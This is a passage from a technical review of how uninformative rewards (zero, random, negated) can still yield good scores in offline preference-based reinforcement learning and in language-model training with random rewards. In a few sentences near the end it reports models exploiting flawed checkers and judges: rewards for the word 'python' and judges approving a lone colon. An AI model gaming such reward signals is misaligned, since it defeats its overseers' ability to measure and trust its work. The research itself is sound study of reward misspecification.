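A high estimate is a strong warning, because it means that even a negated reward produces a good agent. A low estimate is weaker evidence that a dataset is suitable for testing rewards, because the algorithm may fail there with any reward. On hopper-random, the lowest score is 18.4, which gives an estimate of about 1.2, but ATAC scored only 5.6 with the true reward, or 18.8 with the falls deleted, and 22.6 with zero reward. Only the headroom shows this failure, because it compares the wrong-reward agents with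 what the algorithm achieves when the reward is right, whereas the estimate compares them with the best possible score.

The two measures also treat the negated reward differently. On hopper-medium-replay, the negated reward's score of 48.1 lowers the estimated bias to 1.9, even though an agent trained with a random reward scored 77.2. Because the estimate takes the minimum, it doesn't show how high an uninformative reward can score, which someone evaluating a learned reward needs to know.

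### A flaw in the benchmark or a useful kind of robustness

Li and colleagues draw two lessons from these results. The first is that an algorithm's high benchmark score on biased data may come from pessimism rather than any ability to maximise a reward. On a web page about *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, they ask researchers to calculate the estimated bias when releasing new benchmarks and interpreting results for new algorithms.

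This robustness could also be useful. Li and colleagues describe offline learning as doubly robust, since a pessimistic agent can do well if either the reward is right or the data are positively biased. Where rewards are hard to write, it may be enough to collect data carefully and stop each recording when something goes wrong. They also note that more varied recordings can hurt performance when the reward is poor, because they give the agent more ways to survive without doing the task.

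They tested a related idea on 16 tasks from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots and cars incur costs for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every recorded step with a cost and ran ATAC on the rest, with the reward unchanged. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks. They also ran several algorithms designed for safety, and the best of these on each task stayed within the limit on seven. On the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit.

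How useful this robustness is depends on the people who collect the data. Someone has to recognise a bad run to stop it, so the data reflect human judgement about the task even when every reward is zero. But if the data favour behaviour that the user doesn't want, the agent may stick to it even with the right reward. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling the data may not correct social biases such as those of gender or race. They did not test model-based algorithms or tasks where the agent learns from images, and their theory does not account for how hard it can be to find a policy that stays within the data.

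The lesson about benchmarks matters more for evaluating learned rewards, and later work on preference-based reward learning has applied it. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a dataset as unsuitable if offline agents do well on it with wrong rewards, and it repeats the runs with zero, random and negated rewards on its own datasets. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Meta-World datasets from the same source and cites the survival instinct as a reason to choose data carefully.

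*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) moves its main tests from D4RL to the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated control tasks, to avoid the problem. The data there comes from agents that explored without a task reward. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such varied data should make the reward matter more.

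## Later preference-learning tests that check the zero-reward score

Once researchers knew that agents trained on worthless rewards could score well on D4RL, they had reason to check the zero-reward score before crediting a learned reward for an agent's performance. Some built new datasets on which trivial rewards fail. Others kept D4RL and reported a zero-reward score for each task. Some recent papers still measure progress on D4RL's locomotion tasks without doing either.

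### Recordings of robots that are still learning

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Heewoong Choi and colleagues at Seoul National University introduced LiRE, a method for getting more information out of each comparison. They tested it on new data they collected from Meta-World's robot-arm tasks and the DeepMind Control Suite.

Choi and colleagues' main datasets, called medium-replay, contain everything agents did while learning online, from clumsy early attempts to competent ones. For each Meta-World task, they trained agents on the true reward with three random seeds and stopped when the average success rate was near 50%. They checked the rate only every 50,000 steps, so the final rate ranged from 32% on one task to 78% on another.

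A second group, medium-expert, has 600 recordings per task:

- 50 show an expert doing the task.
- 50 show the expert with the object and goal in other positions.
- 100 show an expert doing a different task.
- 200 show random actions.
- 200 show a policy that takes the expert's action half the time and a random one otherwise.

An agent can stay within these data by expertly doing the wrong thing.

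Choi and colleagues then trained implicit Q-learning (IQL) on the true reward and on zero, random and negated rewards. The true reward beat the best trivial reward by 54 to 98 percentage points on the eight medium-replay tasks and by 61 to 80 on the three medium-expert tasks. Agents trained on the negated reward never succeeded more than 2.4% of the time, so the reward does affect what the agent learns on these tasks. The three Control Suite tasks also passed this check. In one, a simulated walker earned 840 points with the true reward and 234 with random rewards.

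With zero reward, agents still succeeded about 25% of the time on drawer-open and sweep-into. IQL fits its policy by advantage-weighted regression, so with zero reward it should copy the recordings, which include some successes.

### How much of the gap 500 comparisons recover

A script supplied the preferences by comparing the total true rewards of two 25-step clips, and it declared a tie if the totals differed by less than 12.5. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 10.

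The usual approach draws two new clips for every question. LiRE instead builds ranked lists, using binary search to place each new clip. A finished list gives a preference for every pair of clips in it. With 500 questions, LiRE uses about 240 clips rather than 1,000, but produces about 5,700 training pairs.

LiRE also drops the exponentials from the Bradley-Terry formula. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total learned rewards of two clips, with every step's reward kept positive, then

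$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

To predict the same choices as before, each total must now equal the exponential of its old value. Totals of 1, 2 and 3 become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, which widens the gaps between good clips.

The table shows percentage success rates on medium-replay, averaged over six seeds. The plain network uses separate pairs and the usual formula. The recovered shares are calculated from the published scores.

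| Task | True reward | Best trivial reward | Plain network | LiRE | Recovered by plain network (%) | Recovered by LiRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| button-press-topdown | 88.3 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 67.2 | −5 | 72 |
| box-close | 93.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 51.5 | 11 | 55 |
| dial-turn | 75.4 | 16.1 | 50.2 | 79.1 | 58 | 106 |
| sweep | 98.3 | 0.4 | 79.8 | 77.5 | 81 | 79 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 79.1 | −3 | 142 |
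| sweep-into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 24.8 | 49.1 | 0 | 45 |
| drawer-open | 100.0 | 25.7 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 97 | 99 |
| lever-pull | 98.5 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 95.7 | 51 | 97 |

On sweep-into, the plain network did no better than zero reward, and doubling the number of comparisons raised its score only to 26.1%. Choi and colleagues compared LiRE with six methods, five of which scored between 20.5% and 25.9% on this task. Without the zero-reward run, a success rate of 25% would look like partial learning.

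Drawer-open has a headroom of 74 points, but the plain network already recovers nearly all of it. The task can therefore show whether a learned reward is better than a worthless one, but it can't distinguish good reward learners from mediocre ones.

The plain network failed partly because its training was short. When Choi and colleagues trained the reward networks for 5,000 passes over the comparisons instead of 300, the plain network's score rose to 32.9% on button-press-topdown and 36.0% on sweep-into, giving recovered shares of 26% and 21%. The zeros in the table come from one training recipe and understate how much information 500 comparisons contain.

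On button-press-topdown-wall, LiRE beat the true reward by 23 points, so the true reward was not the best one to train on. The wider gaps between good clips may have helped, but they were not enough by themselves. The new formula reached only 8.3% with separate pairs, and the ranked lists reached 1.3% with the old formula. On sweep-into, the new formula alone reached 49.7%, so the ranked lists added nothing there. Training on the true reward, stretched in the same way, would be a useful extra control.

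Raw scores also overstate how well the methods do on the Control Suite. On humanoid-walk, LiRE's agent earned 104 points, or 41% of the 251 that an agent earned with the true reward. But an agent with random rewards earned 65, so LiRE closed only 21% of the gap between the random-reward and true-reward scores.

One of the researchers also answered 200 questions for each of three methods, using separate recordings of button-press-topdown. LiRE reached 91%, against 43% for ordinary pairs with the same formula. This is good evidence that the ranked lists also help with human answers, at least those from one person who knows the project. Choi and colleagues give no trivial-reward score for these recordings, so the recovered share is unknown.

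*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* reuses the Meta-World datasets with the same clip length and rule for ties. If the settings match, the published zero-reward scores are a fair reference for its IQL-based baselines. They don't apply to the paper's proposed method, which trains policies differently and needs a separate zero-reward run.

### A zero-reward line for each of 12 D4RL tasks

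*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) also used D4RL but added the missing controls. Its 12 datasets cover HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Maze2D and a robot hand that twirls a pen.

Their method, PreferenceEKF, chooses which comparison to have labelled next. It tracks the reward network's uncertainty with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for updating an estimate after each new measurement. Filtering every weight in the network would take too much computation, so it works with 200 combinations of weights. It starts with 8 labelled comparisons and adds 60 more, which a script labels with some deliberate mistakes. IQL then trains a policy on the learned reward.

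For every task, Zhou and Biyik also trained IQL on the true reward ("GT") and on rewards set to zero ("Zero"). They drew both scores as lines on the task's chart. The lines show whether IQL uses the reward on that task's data.

They give no numbers for the lines, however, and write only that GT and Zero bound the learned policies "for most tasks". This implies that a learned policy finished above GT or below Zero on at least one task, but they don't say which task it was or which of the two happened. A policy above GT would resemble LiRE's result on the wall task, while one below Zero would be evidence against the learned reward.

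On average across all 12 tasks, policies trained on learned rewards did as well as the GT policy or slightly worse. This average is hard to interpret without the Zero scores.

The methods differed much more in how well their rewards predicted new comparisons. A zero reward gives every choice a probability of 50%, for an average log-likelihood of $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so it can serve as a baseline here too. In a test with five sampled reward networks per method, PreferenceEKF scored −0.22, an ensemble scored −0.52, and a method based on dropout (randomly switching off parts of one network) scored −0.77, which is worse than a zero reward. The dropout rewards may still have ranked most pairs correctly, because log-likelihood penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

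Even so, policies trained on each method's rewards performed about equally well. Zhou and Biyik call this a known mismatch between predicting preferences and training policies. Another possible explanation is that some of the 12 datasets hardly need a reward. A table of GT and Zero scores would help decide between these explanations.

The Zero line may also be too low on Hopper and Walker2d, because a constant positive reward might score higher, as it did on Hopper in the audit by Shin and colleagues. However, Zhou and Biyik normalise rewards, which might cancel out such a constant.

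### Gains on D4RL without a trivial-reward run

Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested DTR on nine HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d datasets. The method is meant to limit the damage when a learned reward is too high in places. It combines a decision transformer, which keeps the agent close to recorded behaviour with high returns, and a value function that picks out better actions. Crowdworkers provided the preference comparisons.

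DTR averaged 82.9 on the D4RL scale, against 77.4 for Flow to Better, which Tu and colleagues treat as the best earlier method. Their main comparison doesn't include an agent trained on a trivial reward, so the table compares six of their results with the best trivial-reward scores that Li and colleagues obtained with ATAC. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues used a different algorithm and had deleted the falls from the Hopper and Walker2d data.

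| Dataset | Flow to Better | DTR | DTR's lead | ATAC, best trivial reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 61.9 | 90.7 | 28.8 | 94.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 90.8 | 92.5 | 1.7 | 77.2 |
| walker2d-medium | 79.7 | 86.6 | 6.9 | 76.8 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 79.9 | 80.8 | 0.9 | 67.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 35.1 | 43.6 | 8.5 | 43.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 91.3 | 91.9 | 0.6 | 46.4 |

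About three-quarters of DTR's overall lead comes from hopper-medium and halfcheetah-medium, the two datasets where the reward made little difference with any algorithm in the audit. On the other seven, the average lead is 1.7 points. On halfcheetah-medium, Flow to Better scored below the 42.2 that behaviour cloning reached in Li and colleagues' tests, so copying the data would also have achieved most of DTR's lead there.

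Tu and colleagues also trained a plain decision transformer on a learned reward. It scored 68.7 on halfcheetah-medium-expert, while Li and colleagues' decision transformer scored 81.1 on the same dataset with every reward set to zero. The two implementations differ, but the comparison provides no evidence that the learned reward helped.

DTR may well still train better policies than its rivals when rewards are unreliable. But on these datasets, an algorithm that copes with a faulty reward would score the same as one that barely uses the reward, and only a zero-reward run of DTR could distinguish the two. Tu and colleagues did test the true reward and found that DTR with learned rewards came close to it, but that result is also easy to get where the reward matters little.

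In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with four specialised parts to handle disagreement among crowdworkers. Their tests include six D4RL locomotion datasets, using medium-replay and medium-expert data rather than medium, which is a better choice for at least some algorithms. They compared PrefMoE with three other reward models but not with a trivial reward. PrefMoE had the highest average, though no method won on every task. Because all the methods train policies with IQL on the same data, a reliable difference between them must come from the rewards. The comparison does not show whether any of these rewards, even the best, beat a zero reward.

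The omission matters more for the robustness test, which flips an extra 10%, 20% or 30% of the preference labels. If an agent's score hardly drops, the reward model may be robust to the noise, or the agent may not have needed the reward. Flipping half the labels at random would remove all their information, so a trivial reward is the natural end point of such a test.

### Why researchers keep the old datasets

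One reason to share datasets and benchmarks is to make methods comparable. Yuan and colleagues train every method on the same fixed set of human preferences so that differences in data collection cannot affect the ranking. Tu and colleagues copied the scores of several rival methods from earlier papers, which required using the same benchmark. But a zero-reward score cannot be copied if the earlier papers don't include one.

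Researchers who reuse human labels must also reuse the old recordings those labels describe. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reuses preferences that experts gave for specific D4RL clips, usually 100 pairs per dataset. New recordings would need new human labels, whereas Choi and colleagues could label most of theirs with a script. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) still uses D4RL although its labels are scripted, citing common practice. It starts from just ten labelled pairs and infers labels for thousands more by matching video clips. With so few labels, it is especially important to know how well an agent performs without any.

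*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) keeps the robots but changes the goal. It uses four D4RL robots and scripted users who give different weights to qualities such as energy efficiency, stability and a regular gait. Zero reward trains the same kind of agent for every user, so if agents reliably adapt to each user's preferences, the learned rewards must be causing the difference.

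Researchers who keep D4RL can still check the zero-reward score. For the six locomotion datasets in *PrefMoE*, with five seeds each, this would take 30 more training runs.

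## Language models trained with random rewards

An offline agent with a worthless reward can still use the skill shown in its recordings. Similarly, a language model already has some ability to solve problems from pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used coin flips as rewards while training a language model to do mathematics, and its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

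### Rewards from an answer checker

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program compares the final result of each with an answer key. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. The policy is the language model, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. Each answer receives only one reward, so total reward doesn't grow with the length of the answer the way it grows with the length of an episode in CartPole.

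Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) turns each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all answers to the question. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The table shows five possible outcomes for a group of four answers.

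| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When all four rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so the numerator is zero. The denominator is also zero, so programmers add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. A constant reward therefore has no effect on the model, whatever its value. Some training recipes add other terms, for example to keep the model close to its starting point, and these could still change the model. Shao and colleagues left such terms out, and the model learned nothing when they gave every answer a reward of zero.

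A constant reward produces no update, so it just reproduces the starting model's score. Testing what happens when training changes the model without any information about which answers are correct requires rewards that differ within a group, such as a coin flip for each answer. With 16 answers per question, all the rewards are equal in only one group in 32,768, so nearly every question produces an update. If the coin helps, the reason is not that most of the answers it rewards happen to be right, because most of the answers it penalises would then be right as well.

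Researchers have proposed many substitutes for an answer checker, which is not itself a learned reward. The substitutes need no answer key, and include the majority vote among the model's own answers and the model's confidence. A random reward is a control for these substitutes, just as it is for a reward fitted to human data.

### Random, incorrect and format-only rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised for mathematics, in 300-step runs that differed only in the rule for giving a reward of 1. They tested it on MATH-500, a separate set of 500 competition-style problems. It solved 49.4% of them before training.

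| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain (points) | Final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 | 78.5 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5 |
| Incorrect label | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 | 70.8 |
| Format only | Any answer inside a marked box | 13.8 | 63.2 |

The random reward is the best trivial reward, and the headroom between it and correct rewards is only 7.7 points. The majority vote achieves 93% of the gain from correct rewards when measured from the starting model, but 74% when measured from the random reward. The format-only reward, which is a single-cue reward, did worse than the random reward.

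The incorrect-label reward is misleading rather than trivial. Shao and colleagues took the untrained model's most common answer to each training question, kept the questions where this answer was marked wrong, and rewarded answers that matched it. They suggest this could help because a wrong answer can come from mostly sound reasoning, and because a model has to finish its work and state a result to match any label. Some of the labels may also have been right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checkers, describes a study in which 16.4% of labels built from model answers marked wrong were actually correct. The mistakes came from incomplete answer keys or faulty comparisons.

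Rewarding each answer at random with a probability of 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, instead of 50%, also eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points, although at different speeds. At 0.1%, about 98% of groups contain no reward and cause no update. In the rest, usually only one answer is rewarded, and its advantage is nearly 4.

Other models responded differently. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially with correct rewards but changed little with format-only, incorrect and random ones. Meta's Llama models gained little from these three rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that need few or no correct answers, one based on majority votes and the other on a single training example. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on the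 other models.

Theory offers no obvious reason for a coin flip to help any model. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker's quality by

$$J = 1 - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{wrong answer}) - P(\text{no reward} \mid \text{right answer})$$

The expected push towards correct answers is proportional to $J$. A perfect checker has $J = 1$ and a fair coin has $J = 1 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, so a model trained on coin flips should drift in no particular direction. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards for half of the training questions, and a general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing. When they reversed the rewards for only 40% of the questions, it reached 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with no rewards reversed. The gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B must therefore come from something other than information in the reward.

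### Solving problems in imaginary Python

Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that distinguished Qwen2.5-Math-7B from the other models. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, even though it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on random rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

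The increased use of code could explain roughly half the gain from random rewards. If the model used code in every answer and was right 60.9% of the time, its score would rise by 11.5 points. This estimate assumes that code works equally well on the questions the model originally answered in words.

Shao and colleagues also induced the habit directly by making every answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but it lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2% and that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. They then withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python. The format-only reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect-label reward worked as well as before on MATH-500, so code is only part of the explanation. They mention avoiding repetition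 as another habit that training might strengthen.

A version of OLMo2-7B shows the opposite pattern. It wrote code in 98% of its answers, but 40% of its answers without code were right, compared with 21% of those with code. Format-only and incorrect-label rewards made this model worse, but when Shao and colleagues added the rule against Python, it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively. Rewarding a single cue can also destroy a skill. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic tasks where a faulty checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy was 85.6% with a working checker and 0.6% with the faulty one.

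### Clipping

The existence of a useful habit doesn't explain why coin flips would strengthen it. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability. Let $\rho$ be the token's new probability divided by its old one. Training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\big)$$

where clip replaces values below 0.8 by 0.8 and values above 1.2 by 1.2. If $A$ is positive, the token gets no further push once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2. If $A$ is negative, the push stops once $\rho$ falls below 0.8.

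With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average while $\rho$, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2 only the downward pushes remain, and below 0.8 only the upward ones, so clipping pulls the token back towards its old probability. A token with an old probability of 0.85 can never reach the upper limit, because its new probability would have to be 1.02, so clipping can only pull it up. A token with an old probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at just 0.024, and clipping can then pull it back down. Clipping therefore tends to favour tokens that were already likely, such as those that begin a piece of code.

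When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, random rewards gave no reliable improvement during 650 training steps. Runs without clipping varied widely between random seeds, and some improved by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the comparison with the same settings and got nearly the opposite result: runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping sometimes got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the ordinary, unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares only typical sizes, and the ordinary part averages out over many coin flips, while even a small steady bias from clipping would accumulate.

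Chen and colleagues found that answers became more predictable during training with clipping and less predictable without it, but scores could rise in either case. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues still attribute the gains to clipping, more confidently than in the original version, where they left the exact mechanism to future work. The two groups' experiments have not settled whether clipping is the cause. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent gain from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to the training recipe and the evaluation.

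### Test problems in the pretraining data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the MATH-500 problems in training. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could reproduce the rest of any LiveMathBench problem released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5.

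There is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data. To test whether memorised answers explain the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with long chains of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300. Because the answers had many decimals, the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. With this reward, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

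The new problems are not only more recent than MATH-500 but also need long, exact calculation, so a habit that helps with algebra or geometry might not help with them. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, gives a closer comparison. On the 2024 problems, Shao and colleagues' model gained 15.3 points from correct rewards and 10.2 from random ones. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 20% of the 2024 problems from the first 60%, but none of the 2025 ones.

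Memorisation and clipping are compatible explanations, and Wu and colleagues use both. In their account, clipping makes the model's already likely outputs even more likely, and on MATH-500 these include memorised answers.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked for the memorised answers inside the model by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to a text. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect labels, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text, including the problem, rose. The model was getting better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the text around them. Both measures rose in Llama and OLMo, and Qwen's perplexity on LiveMathBench stayed high.

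Yan and colleagues then copied internal signals from the trained model into the original, layer by layer, to see where this restored the trained model's correct answers. It worked well up to layer 20, but the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could also increase or suppress the gain by scaling particular neurons in these layers up or down. In Llama, copying signals restored almost nothing.

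These experiments help to locate the change inside the model, but they show less clearly whether the change is due to memorisation. Yan and colleagues count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a question that the model learned to solve by switching to Python would also meet this definition. Yan and colleagues also count MinervaMath among the tests where scores changed most. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.37% of MinervaMath's problems, so memorisation is unlikely to explain a large gain there.

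### Prompt, answer box and answer length

Part of the gain may come from an artificially low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when questions came in the official chat template, the standard format for conversations. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement during training brought it back to the level it could reach without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the group behind the coin-flip result, reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training, only two points less than random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method for improving reasoning should at least beat a well-prompted version of the starting model, which needs no training.

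The program that reads the answers can also make a model appear to improve. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example in which the base model states in a sentence that the answer is B, and the trained model puts B in a box. A program that reads only boxed answers marks the base model wrong. Lyu rescored the outputs of four pairs of base and trained models on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. Programs copied from public code measured an average gain of 22.5 points, but a program that read answers in either form measured only 4.0, so about 82% of the reported gain came from the change of format.

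On MATH-500 this effect was close to zero, because base and trained models both boxed nearly all the answers that Lyu's program could read. The position of the answer therefore probably doesn't explain Shao and colleagues' results. A format-only reward could still help a model that keeps writing until it reaches its output limit, by teaching it to finish.

An early control of this kind came from chat training, where the reward is usually a network fitted to people's comparisons of answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on answer length. This reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model, as measured by an automatic judge. Judges often prefer longer answers too, so a learned reward and its evaluation can share the same bias. Dubois and colleagues later built a version of AlpacaEval, a popular chat benchmark,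 that adjusts for length, but length is only one such cue. Gupta and Joshi report that language-model judges have approved answers consisting of a single colon. In another study they cite, a model was trained with a network that scored its reasoning steps, and 43% of the reward it had gained disappeared when researchers rephrased the answers.

### Stronger models

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. Suppose that $n$ of 16 answers are right. With correct rewards, the right answers have a combined lead over the group average of

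$$n\left(1 - \frac{n}{16}\right)$$

When $n = 12$ of the 16 answers are right, the right answers' lead over the wrong ones is 3. Coin-flip rewards remove part of this lead, which Chen and colleagues call the damage. The damage has mean $n(16-n)/16$ and variance $n(16-n)/64$. With 12 right answers the mean is 3 and the variance is 0.75, while with 8 the mean is 4 and the variance is 1. Strong models, which get more answers right, should therefore train more smoothly.

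The formula does not explain why they should improve. The average damage equals the whole lead for every $n$, so coin-flip rewards do not, on average, push strong or weak models towards right answers. The formula is also symmetrical, so the damage is the same for 4 right answers as for 12.

Chen and colleagues found that a distilled Llama model, which had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, gained about as much from random rewards as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. In one run without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, and when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder AIME problems, its score fluctuated without improving much.

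Chen and colleagues conclude that memorised test problems cannot account for the gains. But they report that both the distilled model's base model and its teacher show signs of having been trained on MATH-500. The comparison therefore shows that the effect extends beyond Qwen, but not whether the gains depend on the model's strength or on its memory of test problems.

### Random rewards on newly generated problems

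*Probe with Participation Trophies*, from September 2026, tests these explanations on OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published versions from many points in its training. The test problems are newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model cannot have memorised them.

At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. The developers then continued training on a smaller, curated mix of texts. After 5 billion tokens from this mix, the model solved 13.5% of the problems before any reinforcement learning. Random rewards then added 26.8 points on average, a gain that memorised test problems cannot explain.

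The eight runs behind this average differed widely. Four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between about 8% and 17%, close to where they began. The average change from random rewards also varied across twelve versions from this later stage, ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeding 10 points for only three.

Another experiment tested the explanation based on model strength. The researchers attached random rewards to a fixed set of answers, then trained both versions of the model on them. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the earlier version had written them, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. Both versions were trained on the same number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward, so the difference in their gains must come from the model being trained.

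The researchers also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real test problems. When the prompt contained only random tokens, no score exceeded 23%. The prompt can therefore bring out a useful skill even when there is no problem to solve.

Many of the most striking results in *Probe with Participation Trophies* are the best of several runs. The coin-flip reward contains no information about correct answers, but choosing the best run requires checking answers against a key. Someone without a key should expect an average run, which for most of the later versions means a small gain or a loss.

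Uninformative feedback can also help without changing the model's weights. In an experiment in *TR-ICRL* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B revised its answers after reading reward messages in its prompt. Misleading messages led to lower accuracy than messages based on a majority vote, but higher accuracy than no messages. If the model always gets a question wrong, a message calling its answer incorrect is true and prompts another attempt.

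Researchers still disagree about how much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 21.4-point gain comes from memory, from better habits, and from recovering points lost to the prompt. None of the experiments separates all three. To do so, an experiment would need to train the model on random rewards, start from its best prompt, and use new problems that resemble MATH-500.

### Choosing models, problems and prompts

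Benchmark builders can use a random-reward run to see how much a better reward could still improve a given model's score on a given test. The table compares the average or reported gains in four cases.

| Model and test | Correct reward | Random reward | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 15.3 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B early in pretraining, new arithmetic problems | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
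| OLMo-2-7B at the end of pretraining, new arithmetic problems | 79.5 | 4.3 | 75.2 |

A new reward that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 20 points on MATH-500 would have a recovered share of −18%, even though the gain over the untrained model would look impressive. The same comparison on OLMo-2-7B at the end of pretraining would be much more informative. Early in pretraining, the model learns almost nothing from either reward, so its scores can't be used to tell a good reward from a bad one. Models that have already been through reinforcement learning are also a poor choice, since Shao and colleagues found they improved little with nearly any reward.

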